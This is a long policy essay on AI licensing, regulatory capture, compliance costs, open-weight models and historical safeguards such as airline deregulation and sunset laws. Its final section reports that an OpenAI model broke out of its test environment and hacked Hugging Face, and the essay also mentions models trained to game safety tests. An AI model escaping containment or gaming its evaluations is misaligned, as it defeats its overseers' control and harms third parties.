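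For now, a leading company can charge a high price only for capabilities that no free model has, though nobody can be sure how long this will last. Goldstein and Salib think a short lead is healthy, because the profits pay for the next advance and followers soon compete them away. A licence could lengthen that lead without removing any frontier company. If followers took twelve months to catch up instead of six, the leaders could charge their highest prices for twice as long.

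### The cost of complying

Suppose a licence costs every developer $50 million a year for tests, security and staff. The figure is invented, but any fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.5 per cent of it on the licence, and one with $200 million would spend 25 per cent. Anthropic, at its August revenue pace, would spend less than 0.1 per cent.

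Exempting companies that earn less than $500 million a year changes the result. The table shows the cost as a share of revenue, first without the exemption and then with it.

| Yearly revenue | Everyone pays | Exempt below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 25% | 0% |
| $499 million | 10% | 0% |
| $501 million | 10% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The exemption protects the smallest company but creates a new barrier at $500 million in revenue. A developer that keeps 20 per cent of its revenue as profit before paying for the licence would earn about $100 million just below that threshold, but only $50 million just above it. Its revenue would have to reach $750 million before it earned $100 million again. To avoid this loss, it might turn customers away or sell itself to a company that already had a licence. The threshold would matter much less to a company growing as fast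 as Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose more than sevenfold in the first eight months of 2026.

Start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions of this size spare them extra compliance costs, according to an essay in the legal publication Lawfare. They could be right. A bank that buys AI from an exempt start-up, for example, might still demand the same tests it expects from OpenAI.

A compute threshold creates a different problem, because a company can cross it before earning anything. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October Sacks objected to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would have treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, while the usual American threshold is ten times higher. Sacks said that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That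 is plausible if computing keeps getting cheaper and the threshold stays fixed, although exempting companies with low revenue would spare many of the start-ups.

If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take only 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more small companies, but raising it with the frontier would let increasingly capable models go untested.

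Sacks's objection about fixed costs, which VandeHei and Allen quote, was partly about companies with many small custom models. If every model needed a $2 million test, a company selling fifty customised models would pay $100 million, while a company with one model would pay $2 million. Whether customised models would need the test depends on how the law counts training. Most are made by adding a little training to somebody else's large model, so nearly all would be exempt if only the added training counted. Every one could be covered if the original training counted too.

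### When a company gains from its own burden

A large company may do well out of a rule that costs it money. If its sales stay at q, and the rule raises its price by Δp and its average cost by ΔAC, its profit changes by

q × (Δp − ΔAC).

A company gains from a licence requirement if its price rises by more than its average cost does and its sales hold steady. Suppose a company has 100 million subscribers who each pay $100 a year and cost $60 to serve, so it makes $4 billion a year. A $50 million licence adds 50 cents to the average cost per subscriber. If the company can then charge $101 without losing anyone, its profit rises by $50 million. If 1 per cent of subscribers leave because of the higher price, the gain falls to $9 million, and if 2 per cent leave, profit falls by $32 million.

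The large company could also gain without raising its price, by picking up customers. A competitor with $200 million in revenue would have two million subscribers paying $100 each. If the licence put that competitor out of business and more than 1.25 million of its subscribers moved to the large company, the extra profit would cover the cost of the licence.

A large developer gains from a licence only if it drives a competitor out of the market or keeps one from entering. The licence fee doesn't raise the cost of serving another subscriber, so if three or four big developers all paid it and kept competing for the same customers, they would just be poorer. A free open-weight model would also make it hard for them to raise prices. A critic who claims that OpenAI or Anthropic would gain from a licence therefore has to name the competitors it would exclude, not just show that the company can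 afford the fee.

### Standards taken from the leading companies

A regulator that has never tested a frontier model will probably start with the methods of the companies that have. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that officials who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that one frontier developer produced a complete framework for federal law in June, just as Washington was looking for one. By July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had agreed on a rough outline that included outside testing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

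A licence can shut out competitors if its standard prescribes a method instead of a result. If the law requires only that a model not help an amateur make a virus, a developer can comply in any way that works. If the law requires the particular security team, test suite and internal safety policy that Anthropic already has, Anthropic spends nothing more, while a newcomer has to pay for all of them, even if its model is built so differently that some are useless. ΔAC in the formula is then zero for Anthropic, so any rise in price is profit.

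But the leading companies' methods may be the best available, and a regulator that avoided them to be fair to newcomers could end up with worse tests. Copying those methods is much easier to defend if the regulator also accepts other evidence of the same result.

### Queues and evaluators

In August Sacks said that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the American motor-vehicle offices notorious for slow service, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn, who reports this, quotes no data for it, and nobody could have much before such an agency exists. But queues do grow quickly in an agency with little spare capacity. In the simplest textbook model, an agency that can finish m tests a month and receives a applications takes on average

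1/(m − a)

months to deal with each. An agency that can test ten models a month takes half a month if eight arrive, and two months if nine and a half do. A large developer that submitted every minor update could therefore delay everyone else without intending to.

Waiting also costs a newcomer more. OpenAI can keep selling its previous model during a three-month review. A start-up that spends $20 million a month and has nothing else to sell would lose $60 million, which is more than a year of compliance costs in the earlier example. Carpenter's research on drug approvals also suggests that a regulator takes longer to review companies it does not know. That would put newcomers further behind the leaders, whereas equal waits would leave the gap unchanged.

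Private testers could also come to depend on the companies they test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compared the outside evaluators he wants inside frontier companies, such as staff of the non-profit METR, to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He thought evaluators who earned a fifth of that while working beside its staff would eventually apply to join them, and those on matching salaries would be living on money from Anthropic's own investors. He compared such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before it collapsed.

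Karpf worries that evaluators who depend on Anthropic would be too gentle with it, but the same dependence could also hurt Anthropic's competitors. A testing firm that earned a quarter of its income from each of four big clients would have good reason to serve them first, design its tests around their models and be lenient with them in doubtful cases. A newcomer with one model to test would bring in very little income. Evaluators who hoped for a job at Anthropic might also be harder on its rivals, though probably few would do this consciously. Amodei has since called for embedded evaluators to become a legal requirement, which answers Karpf's point about force but leaves open who would pay them.

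### Open-weight models

Some safety conditions would be hard for an open-weight developer to meet, however much it spent. Amodei proposed in June that companies developing advanced models must have strong security to protect their weights, and that the government should be able to reverse a release. A developer that publishes its weights cannot then protect them or recall the copies. It also cannot see how people use the copies, so it would miss many of the incidents that he wants companies to report.

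These conditions would help the leading companies more than a $50 million fee would. Free models are the main limit on their prices. A law that stopped companies from offering such models in the United States would remove much of that limit, at least for customers who obey the law. People could presumably still download Chinese models from abroad.

The safety argument is also strongest for open-weights models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned that people can customise a downloaded model until few of its safeguards are left. A regulator that refused to approve a model because anyone could remove its safeguards against making weapons would be applying a genuine safety standard, but the refusal would also greatly benefit the frontier companies. According to Kahn, Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular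 risks, but he did not say where to draw the line.

Developers of open-weight models lobby too. Cédric O, a former French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then pressed for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Exempting open-weight models could allow the release of a dangerous one as easily as banning them could protect Anthropic from competition by a harmless one.

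### Official favouritism

An official who can refuse a licence can help a company by refusing one to its competitor. This is easier to hide when the law leaves more to the official's judgement. In the summer of 2026, fear of cyberattacks led the Trump administration to restrict Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, in what Axios calls "improvised regulation". One restriction temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Even if the reason was good, the restriction gave foreign companies that depended on the model cause to look for another supplier.

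These restrictions fell on incumbents, so favouritism would not necessarily protect the companies that are now ahead. Anthropic would be unwise to count on it, because Sacks, who advises the president on technology, has accused the company for months of trying to capture its regulator. If Anthropic mainly wanted to control who gets a licence, it would be strange to give that decision to this administration now. But a later government might be friendlier, and licensing laws usually outlast the people who first apply them.

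### Limits on pace

A speed limit on AI development could keep companies in their present order. Suppose that models could be scored reliably, and that the leader scored 100 and a follower 80. If the law let no company improve its score by more than 10 per cent every six months, and both improved by the maximum, the leader would stay 25 per cent ahead while the law lasted. A ceiling on scores would instead let the follower catch up. If the ceiling were 110, the leader could reach it in six months and would then have to stop, while a follower improving by 10 per cent every six months would draw level within two years.

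The companies have proposed both kinds. Amodei's September essay asks frontier companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress. He wrote that a coordinated plan would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that a careful company should not lose customers to a reckless one, but a limit designed to keep any company from falling behind will also tend to keep any from getting ahead. At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before passing each limit. The first companies allowed past a limit would probably be those with the largest safety teams.

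The leading companies could also profit from slowing down together, even if their ranking never changed. They spend heavily to overtake one another, and much of that spending cancels out, as the courtiers' spending did when they competed for a grant. An enforceable limit would let all of them spend less and keep their customers, which is the attraction of a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, says that Congress had already written the antitrust bill the companies wanted.

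The leading developers would be much less comfortable with a limit that applied only to them, because smaller and Chinese developers would keep catching up. Anthropic has accepted some of that risk on its own. Amodei confirmed in November that the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

### What policy experts expected in 2024

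*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, the best study of how AI companies influence American policy, found little concern about any of this. In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei and three colleagues held anonymous interviews with 17 experts: two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, and ten people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei asked the experts what the companies wanted, then showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered.

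| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it as important, of 17 | An example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | A company publishes its own safety policy, and officials treat it as the starting point |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund laboratories or lend them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
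| Status | 7 | Politicians want to be seen with admired chief executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence the press, which influences officials |

The experts mostly feared weak rules or none, and some had seen companies try to weaken the European AI Act by raising its compute threshold so that it would cover fewer models. A congressional staffer said trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Only three of the interviews dealt with companies using regulation against competitors. In one, the expert thought AI developers were not yet seeking such protection because they had not turned their products into a successful business. In another, an economist said regulatory barriers hardly mattered compared with "billion-dollar training runs".

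The first of those reasons no longer applies, because Anthropic alone takes in tens of billions of dollars a year. The economist's point still holds at the frontier, but not for developers that follow behind cheaply. A $50 million licence could cost such a developer ten times as much as DeepSeek's training run. A former congressional staffer raised a concern closer to the present dispute, that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to spend money to match them while they avoid new spending themselves.

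The counts record opinions, and showing people a list may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not believe companies had captured American AI policy at the time. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could also accuse a competitor of seeking regulatory capture, and Wei and his colleagues suspect some already had.

### Sacks, Karpf and Amodei

Kahn reports that Sacks was already accusing Amodei of regulatory capture in August. Sacks was responding to the investor Gavin Baker, who said on a podcast that he had heard from others that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense. Whoever is right, a second-hand remark is poor evidence of what a company wants from Congress.

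Amodei answered on X that the effect of regulation depends on what the rules are. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, and pointed to the exemptions in its proposals for companies with low revenue or low training costs. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the amount of computing it needs. He thinks open-weight models help only partly, since people still need computers to run them.

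Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that regulation is not the main reason there are few carmakers. Restaurants are a weak comparison, because opening one costs a tiny fraction of what a frontier model does. Cars are a better comparison, because the industry's own costs are the main limit on the number of companies, much as they are in aircraft.

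Karpf, a critic from the other side, believes that Amodei is sincere but says he has consistently asked for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would prefer existing agencies to enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word. He argues that big business does not need to capture regulations if it created them.

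Past lobbying gives the companies some support. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, technology firms have very seldom lobbied in recent decades for regulation that would keep competitors out, although large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage. But the industry mostly asked the government to leave it alone, so its record may be a poor guide to how companies behave when they ask for a new law.

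In his November essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also says that it can do more good the further ahead it is, because other companies copy a leader's safety practices, though being ahead also speeds up the whole field. This reasoning weakens the usual defence of his motives. Someone who sincerely believes that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead has both a commercial and a safety reason to favour a rule that keeps it there. Amodei's sincerity is therefore little help to a legislator judging whether a particular rule is fair.

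The June framework exempts Anthropic's smaller competitors, which a company that only wanted to burden them would be unlikely to do. That is good evidence against the simplest version of Sacks's charge. His objection to a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is stronger, because that threshold could cover companies far from the frontier unless the bill also kept the exemptions. The requirement that developers protect their weights matters at least as much. Read literally, it would stop a company above the size limits from publishing a frontier model's weights, however safe the model was. Anthropic would not have to change anything, because it already sells access to its models and keeps the weights private.

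## Which safeguards have worked, and how would they apply to AI?

Of the many safeguards legislators have tried to stop licences from turning into privileges, seven have a long enough record to judge. The evidence is strongest for separating safety rules from control of the market, followed by deadlines backed by paid staff, general rules instead of individual favours, and court challenges. It is weaker for keeping competitors off the licensing body and for competition reviews, and weakest for periodic review, although nearly every American state has tried it.

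### Separating safety from market control

The 1978 law that deregulated American airlines ended the requirement that a new airline show it was needed, but kept the requirement that it show it could fly safely. The Civil Aeronautics Board lost its power over routes at the end of 1981 and over fares a year later, and it closed at the end of 1984. The FAA continued to certify aircraft, pilots and airlines.

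The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in the 1990s that passengers were paying about a fifth less than they would have paid under the old system. Nobody can know what fares the board would have set, and inflation-adjusted fares were already falling before 1978 because jets had made flying cheaper. But the low fares on flights within California and Texas, which the board did not regulate, also suggest that its control kept fares higher. Fatal accidents per flight kept falling too. Better engines and training explain much of the decline, but it is hard to reconcile with the prediction that competing airlines would skimp on safety.

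The prediction had some basis, though. Nancy Rose, another economist, found in 1990 that less profitable airlines, especially smaller ones, had more accidents. In May 1996 a plane flown by ValuJet, a fast-growing start-up, crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. Investigators blamed a maintenance contractor, ValuJet's supervision of the contractor, and the FAA's supervision of ValuJet. Open entry gives inspectors more firms to watch, so regulators need more inspectors. Later in 1996 Congress also removed the FAA's duty to promote air travel, which was in tension with its duty to police the industry.

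An AI statute could copy the division by requiring the regulator to judge applicants on safety alone. It would forbid the regulator to consider how many developers there are, what they charge, or how a new developer would affect existing ones.

One objection is that having more developers could reduce safety by speeding up the race and creating more copies of dangerous weights to steal. If Congress accepts that argument, it should set a limit itself, in public and for a fixed period. A regulator that could refuse a safe applicant because there were already enough developers would have the same power the Civil Aeronautics Board had.

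### Deadlines with paid staff

Before 1992, drug companies waited a long time for FDA decisions, partly because the agency had too few reviewers. Under the 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay fees and the FDA commits to review targets. Its early targets were to finish 90 per cent of ordinary reviews within twelve months and 90 per cent of urgent ones within six. The median approval time for ordinary new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001, according to Congress's auditors.

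The fees seem to have mattered mainly because they paid for staff. Carpenter and three colleagues reported in 2003 that approval times depended on how many reviewers the FDA had, not on whether fees or taxes paid for them. If so, Congress could have sped up approvals just as much by paying for the reviewers with taxes, without the agency coming to rely on the industry it regulates.

The FDA now relies heavily on industry fees, which pay for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs, and it renegotiates its targets with the industry every five years. Until 2002 the law did not let it spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, so it had more money for approving drugs but not for finding out which approvals had been mistakes. There is also evidence that drugs approved just before a deadline have more safety problems, which suggests that some reviewers hurried.

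For AI, the fees should rise with a developer's revenue and go into a common fund, so that no examiner depends on a particular client. Congress should also guarantee a minimum level of public funding. A proposed California ballot initiative includes some of these safeguards. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, its commission would be supported by registration fees and annual assessments, and could delay an expansion of AI capabilities only in limited circumstances and subject to timelines.

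The hardest part of a licensing deadline to draft is the rule for what happens when the regulator misses it. When the FDA misses a target date, nothing happens automatically, so the drug stays off the market until the agency acts. Making AI developers wait indefinitely in the same way would punish them for the regulator's failings, but approving late applications automatically would reward them for keeping the regulator short of staff.

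A statute could allow a limited release whenever the regulator missed its deadline, which would give a start-up some income while it waited. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Limited release would not work for open-weight models, because a developer cannot be sure that weights released to a few customers will stay with them. For those models, a court could order the regulator to decide by a set date.

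### General rules in place of individual favours

In the early nineteenth century, Americans who wanted to form a company usually needed a special act of their state legislature. In New York, the governing party rewarded its friends with bank charters, and politicians often obtained shares in the new banks. The state's free banking law of 1838 let anyone who could raise the required capital open a bank without a special act. The bank had to deposit government bonds or mortgages with a state official as security for the banknotes it issued.

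The economists Arthur Rolnick and Warren Weber counted 449 free banks in New York between 1838 and 1863, of which 34 failed without redeeming their notes in full. That is about one in thirteen over 25 years that included two severe financial crises, so open entry did not ruin the banking system.

Other states did worse with similar laws. Michigan, which passed its law in 1837, let banks suspend payment in coin during a financial panic, so a new bank could issue notes that nobody could cash. Some owners moved the same chests of coin from bank to bank just ahead of the inspectors. Most of the banks failed within about two years. Minnesota accepted railway bonds as security at close to their face value, though their market price was far lower, and more than half of its free banks failed. All three states had opened banking to anyone, but the security behind the notes was much better in New York.

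An AI test could fail in the same two ways. Developers might train their models to do well on the test's particular questions, much as Michigan's bankers prepared for inspections. Or the test might measure something that has little to do with danger, so a model could pass without such training and still cause a disaster.

Legislatures also found it hard to give up special favours. New York's constitution of 1846 required lawmakers to create companies under general laws, but allowed them to pass a special act whenever they judged a general law inadequate. The 1624 act's list of named exemptions was a similar weakness.

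A clause based on this history would require the regulator to license every developer that meets the published standard and to open any exemption to every developer in the same position. The regulator would need to change the standard as models improved, but it could do so for everyone at once and after public notice.

### Challenge in the courts

The 1624 act let people sue the holder of a forbidden grant for triple their losses and double their legal costs. The multiples matter because many small wrongs are not worth a lawsuit. Suppose that a trader has lost D, would spend C on a case, and has a chance p of winning. If each side pays its own lawyers, as is usual in America, the trader can expect to gain

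pD − C.

Under the 1624 rule the figure is

p(3D + 2C) − C.

If the trader had lost £20, and suing cost £15 with an even chance of winning, the expected result of suing would be a £5 loss under the first rule and a £30 gain under the second. American antitrust law still awards triple damages.

Even so, the independent soapmakers who sued under the act took fifteen years to win. Modern courts can be much quicker. On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar military contractors from dealing with it. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures while the case continued. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the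 company, as Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) reports.

A second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under a different statute. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly (Kilpatrick's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. The dissenting judge did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

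These cases were about what the government buys, where officials have more freedom than they would in licensing sales to the public. But they show how much a lawsuit's value as a safeguard depends on the wording of the statute. If Congress lets officials block any model that poses an "unacceptable" risk, a judge will have little basis for overruling them.

The Statute's damages would be harder to apply to AI licensing. In 1624 the defendant was normally a private patent-holder, whereas a developer who was denied an AI licence would be suing the government. American law largely protects the government from paying for its policy judgements. Keeping that protection makes sense for AI licensing, because a regulator that had to compensate developers for wrongful refusals but paid nothing for wrongful approvals would tend to approve too many licences.

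A better target is a competitor that lies to the regulator. American antitrust law protects most attempts to influence the government, even for selfish reasons, unless they are a sham. An AI statute could impose triple damages on any company that knowingly gives the regulator false evidence against a rival. Honest warnings about a dangerous model would stay protected.

#### The constitutional limits on AI licensing

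American courts have stricter rules for licences that restrict speech. In the 1960s Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state convicted him, although it agreed that the board would have approved the film. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in Freedman v. Maryland in 1965. It objected that an exhibitor had to go to court to challenge a ban and prove the film lawful, with no assurance of a prompt ruling. In one earlier case the first court decision had taken four months.

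The court let the state keep licensing films, but required the censors to either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. The censors had to prove their case there, and the decision had to come quickly. Maryland rewrote its law to comply and kept its censors until 1981. Strict procedure and prior approval can evidently coexist, at least for something as quick to review as a film.

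In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) draw on this line of cases to set out four requirements for a licence that restricts speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. They expect courts to uphold an AI licence that meets all four. But the last requirement may not apply to AI companies. In a 1990 case about sexually oriented businesses in Dallas, the leading opinion dropped it for business licences, reasoning that an owner whose whole livelihood was at stake would go to court without prompting. A frontier developer has at least as much at stake. Congress could still put the burden on the government, and probably should, since the government will have run the tests.

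All this assumes that AI models involve protected speech, which the Supreme Court has never decided. Peter Salib, Goldstein's co-author on AI monopoly, argues elsewhere that AI outputs are not protected speech, stressing that no human can specify or predict them in much detail. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls it "wacky" to doubt that words strung together are speech. Mark and Scher think the US Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms, and also its outputs when a person uses the model as a tool, but not its weights.

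If a model's outputs are speech, a court would be fairly lenient with a rule unrelated to their content. But a test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon does concern content, so a court might demand a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could defend such a test, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful negotiation without requiring proof of an imminent attack. They are less confident about tests for the risk of losing control of AI, which some judges may find too abstract. A regulator would therefore be wise to write a separate standard for each risk, so that the others would remain in force if a court struck one down.

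The same reasoning would be a strong argument against testing a model's politics. An essay in Lawfare points out that even disclosure duties, such as those in California's SB 53, can face a free-speech challenge.

Mark and Scher also conclude that a licence needs a new and explicit law, because the Supreme Court now expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic importance. NIST, which would write the standards under Cantwell's framework, currently has no enforcement power. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a later summary of the research, Mark adds that the government should define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A rule that the regulator "shall" license anyone who meets the standard would largely settle that question. The institute that supervised the research calls it a starting point, and no court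 has yet ruled on an AI licence.

### Keeping competitors off the licensing body

Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. When beauty salons and kiosks began whitening teeth at lower prices, dentists complained, and the board sent at least 47 letters telling these businesses to stop or warning that they were breaking the law. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that the board did not share the state's immunity from antitrust law.

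Under the ruling, a board controlled by active members of the trade it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, not just whether the board followed its procedures, and the mere possibility of intervention is not enough. The supervisor must also have the power to veto or change the decision, and must not be in the trade itself.

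The ruling has had some effect. About two months later Teladoc, which offers medical consultations by telephone and video, sued the Texas Medical Board over a rule that required many patients to see a doctor in person first. A judge refused to dismiss the case, citing the lack of active supervision, and Texas changed its law in 2017. But nobody has shown that the ruling made licensing boards less protectionist. The law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth found soon afterwards that state law gave practitioners a majority on about 85 per cent of boards. Adding a few outsiders does not seem to solve the problem either. Wisconsin has had a "public member law" since 1975, but the Badger Institute, a free-market think tank, still describes the system as dominated by interest groups.

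In North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC, the dissenting justices asked how many practising dentists a board must have before dentists control it, and the majority did not give a number. An AI statute could avoid that question by barring anyone who works for a developer, owns shares in one or has recently left one from voting on licences or standards. Congress would have to put this ban in the statute, because the dental ruling applies to state boards and antitrust law generally would not reach a federal AI agency.

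Many of the people best able to test a frontier model have worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so banning them all from the regulator could leave it unable to spot a clever evasion. The regulator could reasonably let the companies' engineers explain their methods, or even work there for a time, provided that they had no vote and their advice went on the public record. Former employees could vote after two or three years away, once they had sold their shares.

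### Competition review of licences

In 1970 Congress ordered the agency that licensed nuclear reactors to consider competition as well as safety. Small utilities, many owned by towns or their customers, feared that large private companies would keep cheap nuclear electricity to themselves. For each new commercial plant, the agency had to ask the attorney general for advice and decide whether a licence would "create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws".

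The review led the agency to impose licence conditions that required large utilities to sell shares in a plant or carry other companies' electricity over their lines. For example, its appeal board ordered the owner of the Farley plant in Alabama to offer a share in the plant to a cooperative. The order came in 1981, more than three years after the first reactor had begun producing power.

Nuclear electricity also turned out to be expensive, so a share in a plant was often worth less than the small utilities had hoped. In the 1990s, utilities in Ohio asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to lift their license conditions for that reason, but the commission refused.

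Congress ended the review for new applications in 2005. By then another federal agency had required utilities to open their power lines to competitors, and the Justice Department could still bring ordinary antitrust cases. The commission, whose staff were mostly reactor experts, was glad to give up the reviews. They had won real concessions, but there is little evidence that they lowered electricity prices, and they became redundant once a specialist regulator took on the whole problem.

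That history suggests reviewing the AI rules instead of each licence. The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission would examine a proposed safety standard before it took effect, and again every two years. The reviewing agency would publish any less restrictive way it found to reach the same level of safety, and the AI regulator would have to respond publicly. Neither the department nor the commission could delay an individual approval. The review would be especially useful if Congress waived antitrust law to let developers coordinate a slowdown.

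### Expiry and periodic review

A fixed term ends a privilege without anyone having to revoke it. James Watt's steam-engine patent shows the method's strength and its main weakness. Watt obtained the patent in 1769 and it was due to expire in 1783, but in 1775 Parliament extended it to 1800. He and his partner used it to block rival engines. After it expired, engineers in Cornwall began publishing the performance of their engines, and fuel efficiency rose quickly. Much of the improvement came from high-pressure steam, which Watt had disliked and which engineers could pursue more freely without his patent.

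Licensing laws seldom have an end date. Starting in 1976, American states passed "sunset" laws, which close an agency or licensing board on a set date unless the legislature reviews and renews it. By 2014 all but three states had passed such a law, and five had repealed theirs, according to the Mercatus Center. Some states review every agency created by statute, while others review only their licensing boards.

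The reviews rarely abolish anything important. Texas, which has the best-known programme, has closed about 40 agencies and merged about 50 more since the late 1970s, but it has renewed the great majority. The record is worse for occupational licences, of which all the states together have abolished only a handful in forty years. Maryland's reviewers recommended ending forester licences in 1982, 1992 and 2012, but the legislature never acted. Reviews also take time that legislators would rather spend on other things. CLEAR's *Regulatory Administration and Governance* reports that Kansas ended its programme in 1983 and that Connecticut suspended its own that year and restored it in 1998.

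Abolishing a licence does not always work well. Colorado let its licensing of funeral directors lapse in 1983. Forty years later, investigators found nearly 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home there, and in 2024 the state brought licensing back. A low rate of abolition might therefore mean that most licences deserve to survive, but the case of the Maryland foresters suggests that lobbying is also part of the reason.

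Reviewers seem more sceptical of licences that do not yet exist. The Institute for Justice's *Is Licensing a Good Idea?* found that "sunrise" reviews, which are held before a licence is created, recommended a new licence 18 per cent of the time, or 14 per cent without Arizona. Colorado's reviewers recommended one 8 per cent of the time. The institute campaigns against licensing, and these figures count recommendations, not laws passed. In separate work, it claims only preliminary evidence that such reviews stop or slow unnecessary licences.

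A sunset clause is riskier for AI than for foresters, because Congress can let a law lapse without deciding to. In July 2023 the federal programme that protected dangerous chemical plants from terrorists expired because the Senate did not vote to renew it in time. An AI statute could avoid this by making the duty to report incidents and the power to stop a dangerous model permanent, while letting the size thresholds, fees and licensing conditions expire after five years unless Congress renewed them.

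Individual approvals should expire too, so that the regulator can apply what it has learned. A small developer would need protection from delays at renewal. Under American administrative law, a licence for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency considers a timely renewal application. The AI statute should repeat that rule, subject to the emergency power.

### Secret tests

Several of these safeguards depend on openness, but developers who know the exact questions in a safety test can train their models for them. The questions themselves may also be dangerous, because a good test of whether a model can help make a virus has to contain some knowledge of how to make one.

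A secret standard would make favouritism easy to hide. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly completed a framework for new frontier models and declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it evenly. The Center for American Progress, which opposes the administration, points out that under secret rules the Republican National Committee could get early access to a model before an election while the Democratic National Committee did not. It offers no evidence that this has happened.

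A regulator could publish which abilities it tests, how it scores them and what counts as a failure, while keeping the current questions secret. It could release questions once they were out of date, unless they were hazardous. A developer that failed could ask for a second test by a different evaluator with new questions, which would expose many errors without revealing either set of questions.

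If the dispute went to court, the judge and lawyers with security clearance could see the questions, and the developer would receive a summary. American criminal courts have handled classified evidence in roughly this way since 1980. This somewhat favours large companies, which are more likely to have cleared lawyers, so the court should be able to appoint one for a developer that has none.

### Urgent orders

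A regulator may have to stop a model before it can hold a hearing. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That month Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a model after certain incidents. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. In November advisers to California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

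Under Lieu's bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for the court and no end date for the order. The same court heard Anthropic's case against the Pentagon and, even on an accelerated timetable, gave judgment 170 days after refusing to suspend the designation. Open-weight developers have been catching up with the leading models in about six months, so an order that lasted that long could use up most of a model's commercial lead.

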